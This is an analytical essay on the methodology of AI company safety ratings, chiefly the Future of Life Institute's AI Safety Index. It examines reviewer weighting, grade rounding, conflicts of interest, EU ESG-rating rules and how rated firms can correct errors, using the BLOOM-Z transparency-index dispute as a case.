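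The institute has no rule for missing data. On tests for biological and chemical risks, the sheets list "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. These companies may have done no tests, or they may have done some without disclosing them. The institute acknowledges that outsiders can hardly tell the difference, and it left each reviewer to decide how much to mark a company down for not disclosing.

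In Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Z.ai got an F, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- even though reviewers cited a case of retaliation there. There may be a good explanation for the difference, perhaps in how the two companies are structured, but readers can't find it in the published material.

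The methodology chapter doesn't mention AI tools either. At least two links in the Index end with a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, so someone probably used ChatGPT to find sources. This is acceptable if a person then read the sources, but an ESG rater in the EU would have to disclose it.

### Letting reviewers choose the weights

The institute sets no fixed weights within domains because it wants reviewers to emphasize what they consider most important. This has advantages, since fixing the weights in advance also requires a judgement, and staff would have to make it before seeing the evidence. The Current Harms domain has nine indicators, so if each counted equally, the worst possible record on safety incidents could lower a company's score by only a ninth of the available marks. xAI got an F in this domain, where reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child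 sexual abuse material on a large scale, and it would be unreasonable for good watermarking to make up for that.

The drawback is that reviewers may treat companies differently without anyone noticing. The indicator on military use is a worrying example. The grading sheets describe defense work by several companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Mistral gets 10–15% of its revenue from this work. But the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. Readers can't tell whether reviewers also counted it against the other companies without saying so, or whether Anthropic alone lost marks for something its competitors also did.

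The institute recognizes that giving reviewers discretion makes consistent grading harder. It invited reviewers to explain how they had weighted the indicators but did not require them to. A better compromise would be to let reviewers choose their weights but require them to record them. The institute could then publish the average weight for each indicator, and outsiders could check whether a company would still fail if, for example, testing counted for more than incidents.

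Weighting the domains equally is also a judgement. Safety Frameworks has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer treated the indicators within a domain equally, each indicator in Safety Frameworks would contribute about 4.2% of the overall grade and each one in Information Sharing about 1.7%. The staff could change this balance just by moving an indicator to another domain.

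### Keeping reviewers' marks confidential

The usual argument for confidential marks is that reviewers judge more candidly when nobody can hold a grade against them. A professor who grades a company may have students who hope to work there, or a lab that depends on access to its models. Some reviewers might raise an F to a higher grade if their names were published with it.

But an average can hide disagreement. A company scores 2.0 in a domain whether every reviewer gives it a C or half give it an A and half an F. Readers should trust the grade much less in the second case. The institute's account of the grading also omits how many reviewers graded each domain. If there were three, one reviewer who changed a C to an F would lower the company's overall score by 0.11. If all seven took part, the score would fall by only 0.05. Either change is larger than the 0.01 by which Z.ai finished ahead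 of Alibaba Cloud.

The institute could solve much of this without naming the reviewers. For each company and domain, it could publish the number of reviewers, the highest and lowest marks, and the average to two decimal places. In a domain with only two or three reviewers, a company might guess who gave the lowest mark, so the institute could reasonably leave out the highest and lowest marks there and still publish the average, which carries much less risk.

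### How rounding decides who fails

The letter grades also depend on a rounding rule that the institute does not fully state. It apparently gives each company the highest letter whose value the company's score reaches. For example, xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- requires 0.7, and Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. Rounding each score to the nearest letter instead would have changed six of the nine grades.

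| Company | Published score | Published grade | Nearest letter | Average of the six domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 |
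| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 |

The institute points out that one American, one Chinese and one European company failed, and uses this to argue that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter, only the European company would fail. The scores themselves would be just as low, so the institute may well be right that the problem is global, but the three Fs are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

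An F also covers a wider range of scores than the other letters, from 0 up to 0.7, while most letters cover 0.3 or 0.4. xAI and Mistral therefore both got an F even though xAI's score was almost twice as high.

The Future of Life Institute's only explanation is a note under the results table, where it says it uses the American grade-point system for "grade boundaries" and lists some of the letters' values. Its two-page summary only repeats the note. The word "boundaries" suggests that a company must reach a letter's value to earn it, but readers could easily miss this. Rounding to the nearest letter would explain the stray C+ for OpenAI in the opening of the results chapter, although that grade could also be left over from the December edition.

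The scores are strong evidence of rounding down. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud got a D- for 0.98 and DeepSeek got a D for 1.02. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given both a D.

The domain grades seem to follow the same rule. For all nine companies, the average of the domain letters is lower than the published score, whereas rounding to the nearest letter should produce errors in both directions. Meta's domain grades, a C-, three D+s, a D- and an F, cannot have been rounded to the nearest letter. The highest scores that would round to these letters are about 1.85 for the C-, 1.5 for each D+, 0.85 for the D- and 0.35 for the F. These average 1.26, below Meta's published score of 1.32.

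An outsider who has only the letter grades can even get the ranking wrong. Alibaba Cloud's grades average higher than Z.ai's, but Z.ai finished ahead. The institute also says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there. It could solve these problems by publishing all 54 domain scores as numbers and explaining its rounding in one sentence.

### Raters with fixed scoring rules

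SaferAI gives its scorers much less freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) publishes all 780 scores behind the companies' totals, each with the passages it was based on, the reasoning behind it and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic got 75% for having an executive risk officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. A reader who thinks a mention without detail should score zero can see which scores to dispute.

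Outsiders can also check some of the arithmetic. By copying its strongest competitors, a company could have scored at most 47% for identifying risks, 39% for analyzing them, 54% for treating them and 75% for governance. If the four parts count equally, the average is 53.75%, which rounds to the overall 54% that Stelling and colleagues report.

The Stanford transparency index uses an even simpler rule, with each of its 100 indicators worth one point. Wan and colleagues define each indicator, note what would satisfy it, and give an example of a satisfactory disclosure. They also explain that AI agents helped them find information about companies and that the team manually reviewed everything the agents retrieved.

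Raters who follow fixed rules still use judgement, but they exercise more of it before they look at the companies. In the Stanford index, the weight of a topic depends on how many indicators it has. The team gave 12 indicators to how companies acquire training data and 3 to how they process it. For 2025 it split an old indicator about data sources into two, which doubled the points available for data sources. SaferAI's scorers still have to decide whether a vague sentence is worth 25% or nothing, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge is subjective, but readers can see what the scorers decided.

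SaferAI and the Stanford team also have an easier task because they grade what companies have written or disclosed. If a company says nothing about a topic, it earns no points. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade conduct, and a company's silence is much weaker evidence about its conduct.

The institute could still borrow from them by asking its reviewers to mark each indicator and then letting the reviewers adjust the domain grade if they give a reason. This would be a lot more work for the reviewers, who are volunteers. A reviewer who covered every domain would give 333 marks instead of 54. Most reviewers grade only some domains, so the actual burden would be smaller, but the institute might need to pay them or give them more time.

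### When raters share evidence

The institute saves work by borrowing SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and SaferAI knows these frameworks well. But suppose SaferAI overlooks a clause that lets a company's board stop the release of a dangerous model. The company loses points in SaferAI's own rating. If the institute's staff don't notice the omission, their reviewers see the same incomplete evidence and may give the company a lower grade too, in which case the two ratings agree only because they share a mistake.

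A single error like this could change an overall grade. If Anthropic had received a B instead of a B- for its safety framework, its overall score would have risen by 0.05 to 2.71, which would have raised its overall grade to a B-.

The institute also relied on AI Lab Watch for its list of companies' safety research. Since that list stops in September 2025, the staff added newer papers and companies it didn't cover. But if AI Lab Watch missed an older paper by a company it did cover, the institute could easily have missed it too. Another nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supported the research on whistleblowing policies.

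The institute handles this fairly well. It names the organizations it borrowed from, and it uses SaferAI's evidence but not its scores. It also says it preferred companies' own documents to secondary reports wherever possible.

EU law addresses a similar problem in its outsourcing rules. Under Article 21 of the EU regulation, a rater that outsources relevant work remains fully responsible for its obligations. Under Annex II, it must also keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier, act if the work is poor, and be able to end the arrangement. Using a free public list probably isn't outsourcing in the legal sense, and it is unclear whether accepting evidence from a friendly nonprofit would be.

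An AI safety rater that borrows evidence from another rater should mark the borrowed entries and their dates, check a sample against the original documents, and take responsibility for any mistakes. When it finds a mistake, it should tell the other rater so that both can correct their ratings.

### Why raters would still disagree

Raters would still disagree with each other if they published every detail of their methods. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters and found that the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores moved perfectly together.

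The three economists then separated the disagreement into differences in measurement, scope and weight. Measurement differences, where raters assess the same topic and reach different results, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Scope differences, where raters cover different topics, accounted for 38%, and weight differences, where they consider different topics important, for only 6%. The economists also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave on specific topics.

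These results concern commercial ESG raters and may not apply to a few nonprofits that rate AI companies. But they suggest that publishing weights would explain only a small part of why raters disagree. It's more important to show how a rater judged each topic. SaferAI does this, but the Index gives no marks for individual indicators. If a company gets a D in a domain, readers can't tell whether all its practices were poor or reviewers gave most of the weight to the worst one. They would also find it very hard to detect a rater effect.

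SaferAI put Meta's safety framework one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind's, but the Index gives Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. A difference in scope is unlikely to be the main reason, because both ratings cover safety frameworks and use SaferAI's indicators. Both companies published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's paper came out, and this might explain the whole difference. If the institute had published marks for each indicator, readers could check this by comparing them with SaferAI's.

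### Would companies write to the rubric?

A company that knows how a rater awards points can try to raise its score without becoming safer. How bad this is depends on what the rater measures. Stanford CRFM created its transparency index partly to encourage companies to share more information, so a company that discloses more to raise its score is serving one of the index's purposes. AI21 Labs, for example, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. But such gains don't always last. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

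Ratings of written commitments are easier to game, because a company can add a sentence it doesn't intend to follow. Companies can also earn credit without writing anything of their own. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety frameworks, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave them a little credit for signing general commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". Two of the four still got an F in that domain.

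Keeping the weights secret does little to prevent this. The institute already publishes all 37 indicators, so companies know what to write even if they don't know how much each indicator is worth. Secrecy mainly makes it harder for a well-meaning company to decide what to fix first.

Reviewers can catch problems that a checklist might miss if they consider a company's conduct as well as its written policies. In one assessment, reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. A checklist might have given Meta full credit for the policy. A rater can publish a detailed rubric and still let reviewers withhold credit for empty promises, as long as the reviewers explain why.

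Raters have a good reason to keep some test questions secret. If a company trains its model on the questions in a safety benchmark, a high score no longer shows that the model is safe. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Readers can judge whether a test is sensible without seeing every question, so a rater can describe the test in detail, publish a few sample questions and hold back the rest.

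## Disclosing and managing conflicts of interest

A rater could publish its entire method and still be lenient with a company that one of its reviewers hopes to join. Detailed scoring rules make this harder, but reviewers can still judge generously.

A conflict of interest is a stake or relationship that could influence a rater's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to influence it. Having one isn't misconduct and doesn't show that a grade is wrong. A professor with a research grant from Google may well grade Google fairly, but readers can't tell whether she did, particularly if the rating organization keeps individual marks confidential.

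### How conflicts arise

| Kind of conflict | How it could arise in an AI safety rating |
|---|---|
| Money | A company, its founder or a competitor funds the rater or pays a reviewer |
| Shares | A reviewer owns stock in a company she grades |
| Jobs | A reviewer recently worked for a company or hopes to |
| Access | A reviewer's laboratory depends on a company for free use of its models |
| Own work | A rater grades a safety framework that it helped to write |
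| Advocacy | A rater campaigns for a law and grades companies on whether they support it |

These conflicts can also lower a grade. A reviewer who takes money from a company's competitor, or from someone suing the company, has a reason to be harsh.

Free access to a developer's models can create a conflict of interest that is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives API credits (prepaid use of its models) to all the outside organizations that test them. It doesn't consider the credits a financial incentive, since testers mainly spend them on the tests. That is reasonable for a single test, but a university laboratory that relies on free credits every year could lose them if it annoys the company.

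Recital 40 of the European Union regulation on ESG ratings also goes beyond financial conflicts. It lists four threats to independence: self-interest, self-review (judging one's own work), familiarity (being too close to the people being judged) and advocacy. Under the recital, people should stay out of a rating if an objective, reasonable and informed outsider, after considering the safeguards, would still conclude that one of these threats had compromised them. Accountants' ethics codes list the same four threats and add intimidation, which for an AI rater might mean a company threatening to sue.

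The recital covers advocacy only if it stems from a relationship with the rated company. It probably applies to someone who has promoted a particular company, but probably not to someone who campaigns for AI regulation in general. AI raters should disclose both kinds of advocacy, because a rater's political goals can affect what it counts as safe behavior.

### Which EU rules suit a volunteer panel

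The EU rules range from disclosure to outright bans. The table lists them roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

| Rule | What it requires | Suitable for volunteer academics? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Annex III) | Publish the main risks of conflicts, the steps taken against them, the ownership structure and the business model | Yes, but with more detail |
| Yearly review (Article 25) | Look for potential conflicts at least once a year | Yes, before each edition |
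| Look-back review (Article 17(7)) | If an analyst leaves and joins a company she rated within a year, check her last year of work | Yes |
| Abstention (Article 17(4)) | Keep people out of a company's rating if they own its shares or had a compromising tie to it in the past year | Yes |
| Cooling-off period (Article 17(8)) | No senior management job at a rated company for nine months after the rating | Mostly not |
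| Separation (Article 16) | No consulting for companies or investors | For the rater, but not for every reviewer |

ESG raters must disclose all their conflicts to ESMA, but the public learns only about the main risks. ESMA can order a rater to end a relationship that causes a conflict, or even to stop issuing ratings. Nobody has that power over AI safety raters, so they should publish each reviewer's relevant ties instead of a general description of the risks.

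Abstention would be fairly easy for the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers already skip domains outside their expertise. The European Union text also makes a sensible exception for diversified funds, so a professor whose pension fund holds some Alphabet shares could still grade Google DeepMind. But abstaining from grading one company isn't always enough. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in July, so a reviewer who held shares in Z.ai and abstained from grading it could still have helped it by marking Alibaba Cloud down. Someone with a large stake in one company should probably not grade its close competitors either.

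The cooling-off period suits well-paid analysts better than volunteers. AI researchers often move between universities and companies, and few would give up nine months of senior job offers for unpaid grading. A rater could instead ask reviewers to report any job negotiations with rated firms, and recheck the marks given by anyone who joins one within a year. The Stanford team took a similar step when Kevin Klyman left for Google, having a colleague independently review his contributions.

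The ban on consulting makes sense for organizations that issue ratings. Under Recital 39, consulting includes developing strategies to manage sustainability risks, and helping an AI developer write its safety framework is a close equivalent. SaferAI contributed to G42's framework and then graded it. A fully authorized ESG rater would not have been allowed to do both, even with separate teams.

But a complete ban could do some harm. Few people know how to write a good safety framework, and SaferAI's advice may have made G42 safer. SaferAI could advise companies but leave them out of its ranking, or have outsiders score their frameworks. Disclosure and abstention seem sufficient for individual academics. A ban on consulting would exclude many people who understand the industry, probably including Robert Trager, who joined the Index's panel this year. His biography says he regularly advises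 "government and industry leaders".

### What AI raters disclose about their reviewers

The Future of Life Institute says it selected its Summer 2026 panel for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". In 2024, it made a weaker claim about its first edition, saying it had favored academics over people from industry to "reduce potential conflicts of interest". The 2026 methodology chapter doesn't define a conflict, and neither it nor the reviewers' biographies include signed declarations or a list of recusals, so readers have to trust the institute's claim.

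At least one reviewer had a financial tie that readers would want to know about. Stuart Russell was paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness for the plaintiff in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Musk owns xAI, so the case involved two of the nine companies in the Index. Russell testified on 4 May (eWeek, *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, 2026), before the institute sent out the grading sheets on 3 June.

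There is no evidence that this affected any grade. Russell told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity, which does not endorse xAI, and the panel gave xAI an F. But the institute should have disclosed the work, and arguably Russell should not have graded either company. It is unclear whether Article 17(4) would have required him to abstain, because Musk brought the lawsuit himself rather than through xAI, and the article covers ties to a rated company but doesn't mention ties to its opponents. AI raters should write a broader rule.

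Other ties are weaker. David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Index gives companies credit for outside testing. Sneha Revanur's group advocates AI regulation, and the Index scores companies on how they respond to it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who served on the 2024 panel, had been a visiting researcher at Google. None of these ties should disqualify a reviewer. The Index's publisher could disclose each one in a sentence. Its reviewer biographies already mention most of the facts, but as credentials rather than possible conflicts.

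The Index describes the institute as an independent nonprofit without naming its donors. The institute may list them elsewhere, but readers of the Index should not have to search for them. In 2015, for example, the institute announced a $10 million donation from Musk for research on AI safety. He founded xAI eight years later, so the donation probably matters little now, but disclosing it would take only one line.

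SaferAI and the Stanford team handled the ties they reported better, because each disclosed them in a footnote to its paper. The Stanford team also explained there what it had done about them. But a footnote about one person or one client doesn't show whether everyone else had nothing to declare. A short statement from each author or reviewer, including those with no conflicts, would settle this.

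### Two indicators that reward cooperation with the rater

Two of the ten indicators in the Index's Information Sharing domain concern the institute itself. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

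The Future of Life Institute organized this statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It also asked its newsletter readers to sign. But the Index's definition of the indicator describes the statement only as an open letter with broad support, without mentioning who organized it. At least one of the reviewers, Russell, had also signed it, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025).

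The survey indicator is easier to defend. Companies' answers reveal facts that nobody else has published. Cumming (2025), speaking for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five leading companies in late 2025 "a win for transparency." Fewer companies might answer if there were no penalty for declining. But the institute benefits from the answers, and a company could be very open with regulators and the public while ignoring one nonprofit's questionnaire. Some companies suggested to IOSCO that ESG questionnaires should leave space to explain why an answer is missing. The institute could add that space to its survey and show reviewers the explanations.

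There is also a case for the superintelligence indicator. The Future of Life Institute believes that building superintelligence too early could be catastrophic, and if it's right, a company's position on this matters more than its watermarking. The institute also argues that endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. An advocacy group is entitled to grade companies by its own values, as environmental groups do when they score politicians' votes.

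But the indicator measures agreement with one campaign, and people who care about safety can disagree with that campaign. Mindplex, for example, argues that a ban would itself be dangerous. Signing also requires little sacrifice unless the company changes its plans. The results are hard to compare too, because the Index counts the employees who signed at Anthropic (six), OpenAI (four) and Google DeepMind (five), while for Z.ai it reports that the chief executive signed.

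If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would have lifted Anthropic's overall score from 2.66 to 2.73 and its grade from a C+ to a B-. So Anthropic could, in principle, have earned a better overall grade by endorsing its rater's campaign, without testing its models any more carefully.

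Reviewers probably gave these indicators much less weight in practice. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D for Information Sharing, even though Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. But their overall scores differed by only 0.01, so even a small weight could have decided which company ranked higher.

The institute could leave survey participation out of the score and show it beside the grade, as its results table already does. It could also assess companies' positions on superintelligence without asking them to endorse its own statement. The Index notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other companies in several countries stop too. Reviewers could judge how serious such positions are. If the institute wants to keep the current indicator, it should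 at least say who organized the statement and publish the scores with and without the indicator.

### A disclosure based on the institute's own questions

The institute already asks companies good questions about the independence of the organizations that test their models. In its survey, it asks whether these testers have financial ties to the company, governance ties to it or a "material commercial dependency" on it. OpenAI replied that the US and British government testers and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had none of these. It said that Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio had no governance ties, but it didn't include them in its lists of testers without financial ties or commercial dependency.

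Google DeepMind said it pays its testers but never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless writes that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limit the independence of outside testing. By that standard, a reviewer's consulting or expert witness fees deserve attention too.

| Question | The rater would disclose | Each reviewer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
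| Financial ties | Major donors, and any money from rated firms, their founders or their competitors | Fees, grants, shares and free model access |
| Governance ties | Board members or staff with a role at a rated firm | Advisory roles, recent jobs and current job negotiations |
| Commercial dependency | Income or data it would lose if a rated firm stopped cooperating | Research that could not continue without a firm's help |
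| Own work | Any rated policy or framework it helped to write | Any rated policy, test or research they contributed to |
| Advocacy | Campaigns that overlap with its indicators | Public statements they signed that an indicator covers |

The last two rows go beyond the survey, because companies' testers rarely run political campaigns but raters sometimes do. A declaration from an imaginary reviewer might read:

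> I graded Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. In the past year, Company A gave my laboratory $20,000 in model credits, which we use in two projects. I was also a paid expert witness in a lawsuit against Company B. I did not grade either company. I own no shares in any rated company except through diversified funds, and I am not discussing a job with one. I signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which is an indicator in a domain I did not grade. I signed this disclosure on 1 May, before the rater assigned domains, and updated it on 20 June, after I submitted my grades.

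Most reviewers could write a declaration of interests in a few minutes. The rater should collect the declarations before it assigns reviewers to domains, while it can still replace someone who has a conflict, and ask them to update their declarations before publication. It might also set a minimum amount, so that reviewers don't have to declare small benefits such as a lunch.

### How much one reviewer can change a grade

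The institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. Suppose there were four, and one of them graded a company a full letter lower in every domain than she otherwise would have. A full letter is worth 1.0 points, so each domain average would fall by 0.25, and so would the overall score. Meta's score would fall from 1.32 to 1.07, and its grade from D+ to D.

If each domain has *n* reviewers and one of them grades a company a full letter lower in *d* of the six domains, the company's overall score falls by *d*/(6*n*). The table shows this effect for Meta, which needs 1.3 for a D+, 1.0 for a D and 0.7 for a D-.

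| Reviewers per domain | Lower in one domain | Lower in three domains | Lower in all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 (D) | 1.15 (D) | 0.99 (D-) |
| 4 | 1.28 (D) | 1.20 (D) | 1.07 (D) |
| 7 | 1.30 (borderline) | 1.25 (D) | 1.18 (D) |

The right-hand column slightly exaggerates the danger. Few reviewers grade every domain, and Meta already has an F in Existential Safety, so it can hardly be marked lower there. With four reviewers and only the other five domains, its score would fall to 1.11, which is still a D. But Meta is so close to the boundary that one harsh mark in a single domain could lower its grade. The rise from a D to a D+ that the Index presents as an improvement could therefore depend on one reviewer.

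The two companies in the Musk lawsuit were also close to a grade boundary. OpenAI scored 2.28 and needed 2.3 for a C+, and xAI scored 0.65 and needed 0.7 for a D-. Each domain had four reviewers, so OpenAI would have received a C+ if one reviewer had graded it a letter higher in one domain, and xAI would have received a D- if one reviewer had done so in two.

The institute could recalculate a company's grade without the marks of any reviewer with ties to that company, and say whether the letter grade changes. It should not publish the recalculated score, because readers could then work out the reviewer's confidential marks. If the letter changes, the institute could use the recalculated letter grade and explain why.

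Another option is to drop the highest and lowest marks in each domain before averaging. If three reviewers give a company a D+ and a fourth gives it an F, the company gets a D+. This also protects against undeclared biases. But it discards half the marks in a panel of four, and sometimes the reviewer with the unusual mark is the only one who noticed a serious problem.

### Do ties affect ratings, and does disclosure help?

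Some evidence from ESG ratings suggests that a rater's ties to a company can affect the company's rating. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2021) found that companies tend to receive higher ratings from a rater with which they share a major shareholder. This tie is indirect, and analysts presumably rarely think about who owns their employer, so direct payments might well have a larger effect.

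But AI safety raters are mostly nonprofits and academics, who have no shareholders. The closest equivalent would be a donor who also invests in an AI company. It's unclear whether such a donor would have a similar effect. There are too few raters and companies for a statistical test to be of much use. The ESG evidence is a good reason to ask AI raters about their funding, but it doesn't show that their grades are biased.

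Disclosing a conflict of interest may not remove any bias it causes. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. They exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt the guessers had been warned. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

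Similarly, a reader of a safety rating who learns that a reviewer worked for Musk's lawyers doesn't know whether to adjust OpenAI's grade by 0.01, by 0.25 or not at all. Companies may also use disclosures to dismiss criticism they deserve, for example by pointing out that a reviewer who gave them an F had signed an open letter.

These are good reasons for reviewers to abstain when a tie is strong, but they only weakly support keeping ties secret. Unlike the people guessing at the jar, readers of the Index can check much of the underlying evidence, and journalists and rated firms can scrutinize a grade when they know about a conflict. Having to publish reviewers' ties also gives a rater a reason to choose reviewers with fewer of them.

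## Letting rated firms correct facts and reply

A rater with no conflicts of interest can still make mistakes. Its staff may overlook a document, read an old version of a policy, or credit a company with a test that covered a different model. The company can often spot such a mistake faster than anyone else, but it also wants a better grade. A good process therefore lets the company correct factual errors but not negotiate its grade.

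### Four steps that people often confuse

A company that asks for a "right to respond" could mean any of four things.

| Step | When it happens | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Before publication | Nothing directly, but it has time to prepare |
| Factual correction | Ideally before grading | The evidence, and the grade only if the corrected evidence leads to a different one |
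| Published reply | Alongside the grade | What readers see, but neither the evidence nor the grade |
| Complaint or appeal | After publication | The grade, if someone finds a mistake in the evidence or in how the rater applied its method |

Suppose a rater's draft says that a company has no whistleblowing hotline when it does have one. Advance notice only tells the company that a rating is coming. If the company can correct the facts, it can send the web page describing the hotline, and the rater changes the draft. The rater may still give the hotline no credit because the company's own lawyers run it. That is a judgement about what makes a good hotline, and the company can dispute it in a published reply. But if the rater gave a competitor full credit for the same arrangement, the company has good grounds for a complaint.

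A rater that offers one of these steps can easily seem to offer them all. For example, an email on the morning of publication gives the rated firm advance notice but no time to correct anything.

### What EU law gives a rated company

Under Article 15(12) of the European Union regulation on ESG ratings, a rater must notify a company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating, and must do so during the company's working hours. If the company asks, the rater must also provide, for free, the data about the company, including any figures the rater estimated, and the date of the last update.

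Recital 12 calls this "a pure fact-checking tool" and says that companies should have no influence on the method or the outcome. The sensible reading is that a company may supply facts but may not argue for a grade. A literal ban on influencing the outcome would be odd, because correcting a fact sometimes changes the outcome. If a rater gave a company no credit for outside testing and then learned that the testing took place, it would be absurd to keep the old grade. Article 15(14) supports this reading by allowing raters to change a rating only in accordance with their published methods.

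The notice requirement applies only to a company's first rating, not to updates. If each edition of an annual index counted as an update, only Mistral would have been entitled to notice of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, because the other eight companies already had grades. That would make little sense for an index whose staff gather new evidence for every edition.

After publication, companies and users of ratings can complain under Article 19 about the data, how the rater applied its method, or whether the rating represents the company fairly. The rater must investigate promptly, using people who had no part in the rating, and tell the complainant the outcome. Article 19 doesn't list the method itself as a subject for complaint, so a company whose only objection is that carbon emissions count for too much has no obvious ground for complaint.

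Article 20 requires raters to have a procedure for receiving "reasoned concerns" from other stakeholders who give their names and positions, and larger raters must try to reply within 30 working days. This is useful because a company's employees, neighbors or research partners may know about mistakes that the company does not want to correct.

The EU regulation on ESG ratings does not require raters to publish a company's reply, so a rater can follow every rule on correction and complaints without telling its readers that the company disagrees. US regulators, by contrast, once tried to make proxy advisers, which tell shareholders how to vote, pass companies' replies on to their clients.

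### What companies told IOSCO about each stage

IOSCO divided contact between raters and companies into three phases: collecting data, assessing it, and the period just before publication. Most contact took place in the first two.

In the first phase, companies mainly complained about the work involved. One said that analysts changed jobs so often that it had to keep explaining its business to new ones. In the second phase, companies complained that they couldn't tell how raters turned their answers into scores, and some believed they had received failing grades for blank answers. A blank can mean that a company lacks a policy, doesn't collect the figure, or had nobody free to fill in the form. A company can't clear up the confusion if it doesn't know that the blank lowered its score.

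The most relevant complaints here were about the third phase, where most respondents said they had little contact with raters before publication, and often only because they asked for it. Some had very little time to review a report. They also found that amendments after publication did little good, presumably because investors had already read the original.

IOSCO suggested that raters send companies questionnaires with the known answers already filled in, name a contact person, and publish terms of engagement that explain when companies will hear from them. It also suggested that raters tell a company the main grounds for its rating before publication and allow it time to point out factual errors. Sharing the grounds goes further than EU law, which requires raters to share the data but not the reasoning. It makes errors easier to find because the company can see which facts led to a bad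 score and check them. But it also makes lobbying easier, and IOSCO warned that contact between raters and companies can create conflicts of interest.

### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

AI raters have already had a serious dispute about corrections, over a language model called BLOOM-Z that anyone can download. The model came out of BigScience, a research collaboration started and led by Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models. In October 2023, the first Stanford transparency index gave BLOOM-Z 53 points out of 100, one point behind the top scorer, Meta's Llama 2.

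EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, published a long response, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). Its four authors had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%.

Critics said that the Stanford team had missed published documents. The index recorded that BLOOM-Z's developers had not disclosed who owned the training computers, but the critics said this information was in the BLOOM-Z paper, linked at the start of the model's documentation. They made the same complaint about details of the training data.

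EleutherAI also argued that many of the questions made no sense for a research model, and counted more than ten that did not apply. A company that sells access to a chatbot can count its users and see which industries they work in, but a group that gives its model away can't, and secretly monitoring the people who download it would betray their trust. EleutherAI also thought BLOOM-Z had wrongly lost at least seven points on usage rules that its license already covered.

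EleutherAI wrote that such errors could be fixed but that there was "not yet a clear mechanism to do so". But before publication, Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, had sent each company all 100 of its scores with the sources and reasoning, and given it two business weeks to contest them. All ten companies replied, and eight of them, including Hugging Face, contested specific scores.

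Those eight companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. According to Stanford CRFM, the rebuttals more often revealed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and the team rewrote some definitions as a result. The team also notified the companies before the paper came out and encouraged them to publish written responses.

Both accounts can be true, because Hugging Face had a way to correct errors before publication, while EleutherAI was looking for one afterwards. Only 4 of BLOOM-Z's 19 authors were from Hugging Face and 3 were from EleutherAI, so a notice to the company may not have reached the people who knew the documents best. It is unclear whether Hugging Face raised the same errors, because the Stanford team had promised to keep its correspondence with companies private.

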